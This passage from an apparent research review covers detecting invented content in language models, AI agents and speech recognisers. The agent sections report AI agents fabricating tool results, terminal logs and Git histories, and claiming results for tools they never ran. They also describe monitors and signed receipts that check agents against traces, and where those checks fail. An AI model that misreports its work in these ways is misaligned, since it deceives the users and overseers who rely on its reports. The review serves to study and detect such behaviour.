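Post-training has since become a more serious problem than cost. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that for between 40% and 79% of questions, all ten sampled answers had the same meaning. The lower figure comes from comparing word pairs, the higher from comparing numerical representations of meaning. On those questions, semantic entropy is zero whether the answers are right or wrong, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. With the temperature raised to 1.5, 38% of the questions still drew only one meaning.

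The size of the problem depends on the model. By the stricter measure, Qwen3-14B's answers to a question all had the same meaning for 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% afterwards, but a Llama model trained with a different recipe reached only 0.5%. Post-training preserved more of the model's uncertainty over individual tokens, though the AUROC of that uncertainty on the affected questions was only 0.603.

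Long answers cause a separate difficulty, because one invention makes the next more likely. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims of Qwen3 models against the web. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. The model's uncertainty jumped at the first invented claim but fell by half within one token. Across four models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on inventions that directly followed another than on the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later inventions as first ones (10,900 against 2,858). An uncertainty check that catches the first invented detail may therefore miss many of those that follow it.

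### Detectors that read activations

Researchers can also detect invented content without sampling by training a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

The researchers began with thousands of prompts that call for detailed answers, such as biographies, legal cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. They also counted items with too little information as invented, so some obscure but real people may have the wrong label. A human agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a second check on passages with planted errors, the procedure found 80.6% of the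 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

The simplest probe takes the activations h at each token, from a layer near the end of the model, and calculates

probability that the token is invented = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. A stronger version also trains small adjustments to the model.

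On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the stronger probe had 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text had 0.71. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the stronger probe detected 72% of the invented items and semantic entropy detected 39%.

The probes transferred well to new subjects. They scored 0.87 and 0.91 on medical questions that were not in their training data, and 0.86 and 0.88 on mathematics problems. They also worked on text by other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than the others on long text.

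These scores are still too low for many uses. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 records, 50 of them invented, a probe with 70% coverage and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 35 invented records and 95 genuine ones, for a precision of 27%. The illustrative list had a precision of 51% but missed 40 of the 50 invented records, while the probe would miss 15. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever a score crossed a threshold, but to reduce errors meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct answers.

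Probes can also miss a false link between two real things, such as a real paper and a real author who didn't write it, because neither name is invented. A probe needs no outside record when it runs, but labeling its training data does require one.

### Inventions that the model repeats

The uncertainty view is weakest where a model invents the same thing every time. Suppose a reviewer samples ten answers and measures their entropy in bits. If all ten differ, each group has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is log2(10), or 3.32 bits. If nine are identical, it is

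0.9 × log2(1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

If all ten answers are identical, the measured uncertainty is zero. A model that fills a gap with the same stock value nine times in ten therefore looks almost as certain as one that has learned the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, stating that their method does not cover consistent errors. They define confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. By that definition, a stock value that appears every time is not a confabulation, even if the model has no basis for it. The definition is reasonable for their purpose, but a high score at detecting arbitrary errors is little evidence of how well the method detects invented stock values.

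The theory of rewarded guessing is also compatible with repetition. If only correct answers earn a point, the best strategy is to give the most probable answer every time, even when it has only a 2% chance of being right. Training for accuracy could therefore lead a model to repeat one guess instead of varying its guesses. Kalai and colleagues did not test this deduction from the scoring rule.

Several studies measure how often models repeat an error, whatever its cause. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more.

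Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on the consistent ones. The second result is nearly true by definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their lack of variation. The probe results are more informative, because the selection did not force the probes to fail. For probes trained and tested on the same set of questions, AUROC fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

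Tan and colleagues raised scores on consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 by combining the original probe with one that read the answer through a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer.

The 2026 article on rewarded guessing tested stronger models, though the test was meant to compare scoring rules. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The published scores are enough to calculate how many wrong answers and how many correct ones this check removed. The last two columns are approximate because the scores are rounded.

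| Model | Wrong answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Share of wrong answers removed | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 33% | 8% |

The check missed about a third of the wrong answers for three of the models and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had left about a third of the questions unanswered before the check, so its remaining errors were probably the more confident ones. If so, checks of this kind will catch a smaller share of errors as models learn to decline when unsure. However, two matching answers are weaker evidence of a fixed error than 16, and more samples would probably have exposed some of the errors the check missed.

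None of these figures is a rate of consistent invention, because they include errors of every kind. The same caution applies to two papers from 2025. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that a Mistral model made about 20% of its errors with high certainty in one set-up, and *HACK* found shares between 9% and 43% across several models and three measures of certainty. Both papers studied questions that the model could answer correctly in other circumstances, so these were ordinary errors about facts the model had learned. They show that a model can be certain and wrong, but the share of invented content that repeats remains unmeasured.

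Activation probes may have trouble with stock values for a related reason. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether the output is true. An error based on a strong association therefore looks like the recall of a fact. A textbook name or sample address is based on such an association, so a probe might pass it as genuine. But a probe could learn to flag a particular default name if its training data contained many labelled examples. These studies do not test either possibility directly.

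### What each method would miss

Lists and uncertainty measures should therefore catch different errors, with some overlap. This too is a deduction, because none of these studies tested both on the same answers. An invented birthday that changes with every attempt has high entropy but seldom matches a list, while a default that the model repeats every time has low entropy and is the easiest kind of string to list, as the repeated passwords showed. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are an example of the overlap, because they differed from one another and one was 1 January.

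Both methods would miss a wrong answer that only one model consistently gives to a question if it doesn't resemble any known filler. The small overlap between Qwen and Llama suggests that many consistent errors are like this. Checking answers against a second model is a promising way to catch them, but it should help less with defaults that many models share, such as the number 7.

The wording of the question can also decide the result. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to use the name Aris Thorne for invented experts, were asked ten times to name the head of an obscure laboratory. It might answer "Aris Thorne" nine times, for an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If it were also asked where the expert had trained, and it named a different university each time, no two answers would mean the same and the entropy would be 3.32 bits. Splitting the answer into single claims, as Farquhar and colleagues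 did with biographies, would flag the university but not the name.

Asking the same model about the heads of several unrelated laboratories would expose the repeated name. This test needs no prepared list but, like semantic entropy, it requires access to the model. A reviewer who has only a finished document can still search it for stock values or run it through another model with a trained probe.

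## The view that only the record settles it: agents' logs and tool results

If an AI agent reports that it ran a test and the test passed, the direct way to check is to look at a record of what ran, because neither a list of stock values nor a measure of uncertainty can show what happened. In the same way, a reader can check a reference by looking it up, and a tester can check an attack string by trying it. This approach suits agents especially well because the software around them can record everything they do.

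### How an agent's work leaves a record

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file reader, a database or a weather service. The model can't run a tool itself, so it writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments (the values the tool needs, such as a city and a date). Ordinary software called the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the model's prompt. The model then writes another call or a final answer. If the harness saves every call and output, this record, called a trace, doesn't depend on the model's own account.

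A model can put a made-up value into a call or misreport in its answer what it did and what came back. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, defines both errors by comparison with the trace. It counts an argument as invented if its value appears in neither the trace nor the user's request, and an action as invented if the agent claims to have performed it but the trace doesn't contain it. Whether a value looks like filler doesn't matter under these definitions.

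*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, lists 53 incidents of fake terminal logs, fake data fields and similar false evidence. In one, an agent caused a crash and then made up a history of changes in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. Such a history can look normal, but Git stores each change under an ID calculated from its contents, so anyone with access to the project can check whether a claimed change exists. The incidents show that agents fabricate logs, but they can't show how often this happens.

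### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured the rate of fabrication in a controlled experiment. They gave four agents 30 tasks in a small computer system with real files, databases and a local web server, then made the tools fail in nine ways. Each task had another route to the answer, and the researchers knew the correct result.

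Of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer and 37.1% in an honest failure, such as a report that the data were unavailable. In the other 17.3%, the agent fabricated, stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the type of fault mattered more than the model. The table shows six of the nine faults.

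| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The figure for partial data is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where that fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return.

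A further experiment varied the faulty output at the same point in the same tasks to test whether its content was responsible. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. This is good evidence that plausible content leads to fabrication more than failure itself does, although the gap was small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% with partial data and 33% with a refusal).

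The agents seldom checked the data they received. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they retried the faulty call at most once. An instruction to report missing data honestly cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents hadn't detected the gaps.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper divide with a simpler task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for single values, such as an account balance, from fictional company systems whose tools never returned a usable answer. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model stated a value anyway or, very rarely, gave a false reason for withholding it. This happened in 45.3% of cases where the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, and never when the tool reported an error.

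The rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when the researchers told the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval had worked. So the model could usually recognise a failed retrieval if it had to classify the result first. But even with clear errors, Kaynar's agents still fabricated in 15.3% of runs where permission was denied. Their tasks took several steps, which may have left more room for guessing.

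### Inventions made from real fragments

In one of Kaynar's tasks, the rows of a file added up to $48,750. The faulty tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000. Checking this number against a list of stock values would not reveal the error. The agent didn't invent the number, which was the correct sum of the rows it received, but it had no basis for claiming that the total covered all rows. Repeated sampling might not help either, since an agent that adds up the same rows again should get the same total.

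Agents can also fill in truncated text with invented details. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a simulated screen showed error messages that broke off partway, including "ERROR 502: Gateway Ti...". From these, the model described a 30-second timeout and a retry mechanism, neither of which appeared on the screen. The researchers had set the temperature to 0, so random sampling does not explain the added details.

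Thirty seconds is a common timeout in real software. The system that Kaynar and colleagues built, for example, stopped any shell command after 30 seconds. Someone could put the value on a list of likely placeholders because it is so common, but only the settings of the system in question can show whether such a timeout is real.

An invented argument in a tool call can do more damage than an invented answer because it determines which data the agent retrieves. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that analysed factory data. When asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the agent searched the database for BOND-1. The station's real ID was S4, so the search found nothing, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures even though it had the highest failure rate on the line that week.

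BOND-1 is a sensible name for a bonding station, and nothing marks it as filler. In a test with 72 tool calls, the model Qwen3-32B invented 43% of such identifiers. The rate fell to zero when the software accepted only identifiers from the factory's list. The restriction almost guarantees that result, and an agent could still pick the wrong station from the list.

Coding agents make similar mistakes with the names of files and program parts. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of one coding agent and found that 43.9% of them contained calls that relied on something false, such as a file that did not exist. There were 9,595 such calls in total. In one example, the agent tried to load a component called env instead of Env. In another, it looked for textual.src when the folder was src/textual. Both names are slight variations on real ones, so a list of common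 fillers would not include them.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch fabrications with a monitor, a second system that follows the agent's work. Their first version simply asked a language model whether the final answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. They replaced this question with a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

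1. The monitor extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and then checks that.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the monitor recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. This happens before any rejection under the first check, since a correct total may appear in no tool output.
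4. For the remaining answers, a language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which may revise it once. With this monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication fell only to 13.4%. The checks don't account for all of the improvement, because the monitor also used a language model to advise the agent during the task.

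The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, fabrication didn't fall at all (40.7%). In the revenue example, recalculating the total from the retrieved rows gives 32,000 again, so the answer passes. The monitor's advice didn't help much either, because it started only after a visible error, and truncated data don't produce one. A check would need a record from outside the tool output, such as the number of rows in the original file, to detect the missing rows.

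The first check is also lenient, since a single genuine value is enough to pass it. Stricter checks produce false alarms. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an answer if any number in it was missing from the tool outputs. Of the 62 GPT-4o-mini answers it withheld, only 24% were wrong, although 56% of the model's answers were wrong overall. One reason was that the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

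Checks on arguments have the same problem. In *CONFETTI*, a set of 109 conversations in which people played both the user and the agent, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to reject any argument that the conversation did not explicitly mention. It accepted between 36.3% and 72.4% of the arguments written by 11 models, and only 83.1% of those written by people. For instance, the rule rejects a correct airport code if the conversation never gave it, even when the code is common knowledge.

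A grounding check isn't necessarily more precise than a list of stock values. If we treat the human arguments as genuine, the check's false alarm rate is 16.9%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 arguments are invented and the check catches all of them. It would also flag about 161 genuine ones, so its precision would be 24%, compared with 51% for the illustrative list.

Checks are more precise when they examine the real system instead of the text of a conversation. Before a coding agent's call runs, the program by Shan and colleagues identifies what the call depends on, such as the existence of a file, and looks for it on the computer. If the result is uncertain, the program allows the call. On 2,508 labelled calls, its precision was 94%, and the published scores imply that it caught about 72% of the faulty ones. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds.

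### Results without any tool call

An agent can also report a result without having run anything. Gurram rescored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Except for the calendar, the tools always return the same output for the same request, so Gurram could usually work out what a correct call would have returned. A program then checked whether the agent had made the right calls with the right arguments and whether the values in its answer matched the outputs.

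Gurram counted how often agents in one set of 2,150 traces reported a tool result when no tool had produced any output. The share was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judged to be fabricated.

The design of the test harness caused much of this. A model was supposed to write a tool call, then stop and wait for the output. Nothing forced it to stop, and some models went on to write a final answer in the same response. The harness checked for a final answer first, so it accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 traces in which a commercial model's agent ran no tool. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of traces with this harness but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface.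 The rates therefore describe each model with this harness and aren't general rates of invention.

The study is stronger evidence of how much a reader can miss without the trace. A simple text comparison rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct, while the check against the trace passed 5.6%. In most of the failing answers, the agent named the right city or event but had run no tool. Three people also judged 100 answers using only a short description of each task. The trace check could score 85 of these answers, and it disagreed with their majority judgment on 18. The tool outputs supported the trace check in 16 of those cases and the people in none, and two were unclear. Eight of the 18 were plausible results from agents that had run no tool.

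A value can also match the tool output and still be wrong. In another experiment, Gurram secretly replaced one argument in the first call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London, and the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. An agent that reports Manchester's temperature as London's has copied the tool output correctly, so the checker must also compare the call with the user's request.

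### What a signed receipt can prove

A trace is useful only if nobody has altered it and the reader can tell which call supports which claim. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes that the harness issue a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output, such as the sender of an email. It also contains hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code.

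The harness then calculates a signature from the main fields and a secret key:

signature = HMAC(ID, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

HMAC is a standard function whose result is practically impossible to reproduce without the key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen. It receives the tool output and the receipt's ID, and must attach an ID to each claim in its answer. For a claim that Alice sent five emails, the checker finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claimed number with the recorded one. For a claim that there were no emails, the checker confirms that the search returned none.

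In the format that Basu prints, the signature doesn't directly cover the number of results or the key facts, so someone with access to the stored receipts could alter these without invalidating it. The change could be detected only if the operator had kept the full output, which the signed hash does protect. The same key both creates and verifies signatures, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds it.

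Basu tested the system on 1,800 made-up agent responses, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, a likelihood ratio of about 23. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45% and wrongly flagged 12%, a ratio of about 4. The comparison favours receipts because Basu planted mainly errors that receipts can reveal, such as a changed count or a call that never took place. Errors in real use may be subtler.

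A valid receipt proves only that the harness ran a particular tool on a particular input and received a particular output. The output may still be false or incomplete, and the agent may have asked the wrong question or reasoned incorrectly from the answer. The search for BOND-1 would have produced a valid receipt showing zero results, and the claim of no failures would have passed. The revenue total of 32,000 would also have had a valid receipt, even though it covered only half the file.

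### When agents do fill a gap with a stock value

Supporters of lists can point to clear examples in tool calls. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested models as phone assistants. In one conversation, a user wanted to know how many airline points he had. The assistant asked for a name and an ID number, but the user gave only the name Bob. The model then called the airline tool with the passenger ID 123456789, despite instructions to leave unknown fields empty.

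The theory of common fillers predicts a stock value here because the field requires an ID number and nothing in the conversation suggests a particular one. BOND-1 had a more informative context, in which the word "bonding" and the usual style of factory codes suggested a more specific guess. This difference fits the finding that models rely less on frequency when the context is informative, but two examples can't confirm it.

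In a live booking system, the ID 123456789 would be strong evidence that somebody made it up. If airlines assigned nine-digit numbers at random, only one passenger in a billion would have it. But either a model or a person filling in a form could have invented it.

*Seal-Tools* (2024), a paper on training data for agents, reports the same habit. A language model asked to write example tool calls tended to use "general and repetitive concepts" that the request had not mentioned. The examples improved when the model first generated sample values for each tool. The paper gives no figures for how often the problem occurred.

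None of these studies counted how many fabricated logs, tool results or arguments contained a stock value, so they don't show what share a list of stock values would catch. HammerBench's hallucination rate can't be used to estimate that share because it counts wrong argument names rather than suspicious values. Gurram's rule for fabrication explicitly excludes answers that consist only of a placeholder.

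That exclusion allows a rough estimate of how many fabricated answers were only placeholders. The rule flagged 331 traces, and a language model acting as judge also labeled 96.4% of them, or about 319, as fabricated. Those 319 made up 66.3% of the traces the judge labeled fabricated, which implies a total of about 481. When Gurram stopped counting pure placeholders as fabricated, the share rose to 73.0%, which implies a total of about 437. The difference of 44 suggests that roughly 9% of the fabricated answers consisted only of a placeholder.

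This estimate depends on one model's judgement and one unusual harness. It also misses answers that combined a stock value with other content, so the full share could be higher. A better count should be possible, since Gurram and Kaynar's team have both published their traces. Until someone makes that count, the clear cases are a reason to check records with suspicious values first, but not to trust records without them.

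Some placeholders in an agent's answer come from the tool. Sethi and colleagues describe how a model may answer a question about a balance with "#Zx!!", their example of a corrupted value, or pass on "[REDACTED]" as if it were the answer. They count this as fabrication because it misinforms the user, although the model copied the string rather than inventing it. The answer would pass a simple grounding check because the string appears in the tool output. Searching the answer for a list of placeholders would catch it, so in this case a list works better than comparing the answer with the trace.

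### False alarms from test systems

Developers fill test systems with invented people, accounts and files because real ones would raise privacy and safety problems. A stock value in such a system is usually correct. The instructions for generating HammerBench's test requests suggest test.jpg as an image name, and one of its sample users asks about a car with the licence plate PDX-1234. An assistant that puts PDX-1234 into its tool call has done what the user wanted, but a check against a list of suspicious values might flag the plate.

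A value that is common in genuine records is poor evidence of invention, as with sample addresses in manuals. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a log comes from a live system or a test before treating its values as evidence.

Placeholders also get into tool calls from the prompt. Gurram's prompt showed models the format of a tool call with {"param": "value"} but didn't list the real argument names. In some calls, the model copied "param" as the name of an argument, so the fault lay partly with the prompt.

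Even a test's answer key can be wrong. Gurram compared the stored solutions with the questions and found a contradiction in 360 of 945 tasks. In some, the program that generated the tasks had picked a new random value for the solution instead of using the one in the question. In others, it had stored the same placeholder call every time. An agent that used the value from the question would seem to have made it up if it were scored against such a key. Gurram had to rebuild the solutions from the questions before scoring the agents.

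In an extreme case, the record of a fabrication may contain no model output. The first tests for *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), a system meant to prevent fabrication by agents that work unattended, recorded two rival systems as fabricating every result, but no language model had run in any of the 2,100 trials. The researchers had added a setting that the agent software rejected within a second. The scripts hid the error and reported success, a later check found that the work was missing, and the test software recorded a fabrication. The researchers noticed only because a rate of 100% looked too neat, and they admit they would have published a false rate of 30% without question. They changed the scripts so that a program ending without an error no longer counted as success, then repeated all the trials.

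## Speech transcripts: the best-measured test

Speech researchers have counted how often invented text contains a stock phrase, which the studies of agents' logs did not do. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words a speech recogniser writes for a clip of rain or a barking dog are invented. Researchers can run the recogniser on thousands of such clips and count how often the same phrases recur.

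### Why Whisper writes text over silence

Most of this research uses Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio and released for anyone to run. One half of the model turns sound into lists of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, uses those numbers and the text it has already written to produce the transcript one token at a time. The decoder is a language model whose prompt includes sound, so it can write text typical of transcripts even when the sound contains no words. The decoder also estimates the probability that a clip has no speech, and OpenAI's software uses this estimate to discard some of the text.

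Much of what Whisper writes over silence sounds like the end of an online video. Healy (2025), in *The Sound of Silence*, relays reports from users in several languages. In Arabic, complete silence produced the credit "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". German users got a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and Romanian users got a reminder to like and subscribe. One user suggested that Whisper learned to associate silence with credits from subtitled YouTube videos, because subtitlers often add a credit at the end, over music, applause or silence. The phrases fit this explanation well, but it is a user's inference, not based on a search of the training data.

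*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) supports the general idea with a controlled experiment. It trained five versions of a small recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks. One version learned only from the original transcripts. The other four also learned from extra recordings, equal to about 8% of the original set, paired with transcripts of something else.

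In one version of the training data, many recordings shared the same wrong transcripts. Most errors by the model trained on this version were copies of those transcripts. About 8% of its output on the test recordings was invented, compared with 1–2% for the other models. In another version, each wrong transcript appeared only once. The model trained on that version also invented text, especially when the researchers put a burst of noise before the speech, but it rarely copied more than an occasional name or term from its training data.

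Wrong transcripts led one model to produce stock phrases and the other to produce varied inventions, depending on whether the transcripts repeated the same text. This is good causal evidence for the list view's mechanism, although the models were small and trained mainly on recordings of people reading aloud. It also shows that a model can invent fluent text that no list of stock phrases would include.

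### The Bag of Hallucinations

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on 301,317 clips without speech. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them, or about 121,000. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of this invented output, and a list containing only "thank you" and "thanks for watching" would have covered about 35% of it.

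The researchers compiled the most frequent outputs into a list called the Bag of Hallucinations. A phrase had to appear more than four times and be rare in ordinary language, with a log probability below −10. The rarity filter keeps the list from deleting things people often say, but it also excludes "thank you", the most common invention. This lowers the false alarm rate but loses about a quarter of the possible coverage. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that the team's published files contain 30,407 phrases before filtering and 294 afterwards.

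To clean a transcript, a program removes loops, in which Whisper repeats a word or phrase over and over. It also runs a string search for the listed phrases and deletes any it finds. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech to which they had added other sounds, and measured

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) ÷ words actually spoken

The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add more words than the speaker said. It was 104.8% before cleaning and 17.1% afterwards. A good voice detector, a separate program that finds the speech in a recording, reduced it to 8.0% on its own. Using both the detector and cleaning reduced it to 6.5%.

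The list and loop removal helped, but the voice detector alone left fewer than half as many errors. The researchers did not test the list separately from loop removal, so the fall from 104.8% doesn't show how much the list contributed. Much of the improvement may have come from loop removal, because a few loops can greatly raise the word error rate. In Zolkepli's tests, leaving out the roughly 1% of clips with long loops cut one model's rate from 60.7% to 33.9%.

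Barański and colleagues also report that cleaning reduced the number of detected hallucinations to zero. This result is partly circular, because they counted a hallucination as detected if the transcript contained a loop or a listed phrase, and the cleaning program removes both. They would not have counted an invented sentence that was not on the list, before or after cleaning. The word error rate is better evidence because it compares the transcript with what the speaker said.

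### How well a list works on new recordings

A list should be tested on clips that weren't used to build it. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) did this with a much smaller list. They collected 11 frequent phrases from Whisper's output on 1,200 clips of everyday sounds, then deleted exact matches from its output on three other sets.

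| Test clips | Clips with text, before the list | After the list | Share of inventions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds, same collection | 44.25% | 38.75% | 12% |
| City sounds | 76.08% | 75.41% | 1% |
| Mixed sound events | 21.35% | 18.11% | 15% |

A voice detector brought the average over the three sets down from 47.2% to 5.2%. The list did badly even though it included "thank you" and "you". Some invented phrases depended on the sound, such as "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog. Others nearly matched a listed phrase. The list contained "the train is coming", but Whisper transcribed a car horn as "the train is coming up", so deleting exact matches would not have emptied that transcript.

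A larger list matched far more of Whisper's output. Zolkepli merged four public collections into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages and compared it with Whisper's output on 4,421 real clips in which a voice detector had found no speech. The whole output was a phrase from the lexicon in 53.6% of cases with the large-v3 model and 72.1% with the smaller turbo model. The share of outputs on voice-free audio that match a list ranges from 1% to 72%, depending on the list, the model and the sounds.

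A large lexicon also matches more genuine speech. In speech clips from the same collection, 18% to 22% of outputs were also lexicon phrases. These figures give a likelihood ratio between about 2.4 and 4, far below that of Irregular's repeated password. The true ratio could be somewhat higher, because Zolkepli chose recordings on which a model had failed, and some of the matches in the speech clips may also be inventions.

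Zolkepli concludes that a list works only when the audio is already known to be blank. A reviewer hardly needs a list then, because every word in the transcript is wrong and the software can delete all of it. A list would be most useful when the audio has been lost, but then the reviewer can't tell whether a speaker really said "thank you".

The size of the lexicon is a misleading guide to how repetitive Whisper is. Of 39,476 entries Zolkepli examined, 35,594 had occurred only once, and most of those were fragments of five words or more. Whisper's output combines a few very common phrases with a huge number of rare ones, so adding more rare phrases to a list makes it longer but not much better at catching new inventions.

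### Inventions in real speech

Recordings without speech are easy to score but unlike most of what people transcribe. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) therefore studied invented text in transcripts of real speech in *HALAS*. They ran seven speech recognisers on 119 hours of company earnings calls and selected 3,611 clips, mostly short, on which the recognisers disagreed strongly. Two people listened to each clip and marked any words in the transcripts that had no phonetic connection with the recording. A third person settled their disagreements.

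On average, the models invented something in 30.9% of these clips, but the researchers deliberately chose difficult audio, so this rate isn't typical. For comparison, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) found inventions in 1.4% of segments in 2023 tests of Whisper on recordings of real speech from a research archive on aphasia, a language disorder.

The inventions in *HALAS* were again repetitive. On average, a model's ten most common phrases accounted for 55% of its inventions, and its top 30 for 75%. The top-ten share ranged from 34% for Nvidia's Canary-1B-Flash to 83% for Parakeet, another Nvidia model. This is the best available evidence that repeated inventions are not limited to silence or to Whisper. However, the researchers chose each top ten from the same inventions they then counted, so the lists would probably cover a smaller share of the inventions in new recordings.

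A bigger problem for a list of warning signs is that the phrases all seven models invented would look normal in a transcript of a business call. There were thirteen: "you", "okay", "thank you", "good", "the", "thank", "but", "that", "yeah", "and", "ahead", "question" and "you know". "Ahead" and "question" even suit the setting, since the host often tells an investor to go ahead with a question. The models may have been guessing words that fit the occasion, although the study did not test this.

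The inventions that a list can cover may be the less harmful ones. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to rate how much each invention changed the meaning. Parakeet, with the most repetitive inventions, mainly added minor words. Canary-1B-Flash had the least repetitive inventions, and more than 38% of them were severe. It makes sense that adding "okay" does less damage than inventing a sentence, though the pattern does not hold perfectly across all seven models.

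A stock phrase can still replace something important. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper wrote "Thank you." In another, a speaker in a medical recording said "probably i i had asthma" and a different recogniser wrote "What about Erasmus?" A list of stock phrases might flag the first error but would not flag the second.

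### Testing the list against other detectors

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to *HALAS* by the same team, tested a phrase list, which the *HALAS* benchmark did not include. The team searched Whisper large-v3 transcripts for phrases they had collected from transcripts of non-speech audio. The list had an AUROC of 0.538, where 0.5 is guessing. A second version, which flagged a phrase only if it was missing from a correct human transcript, scored 0.776.

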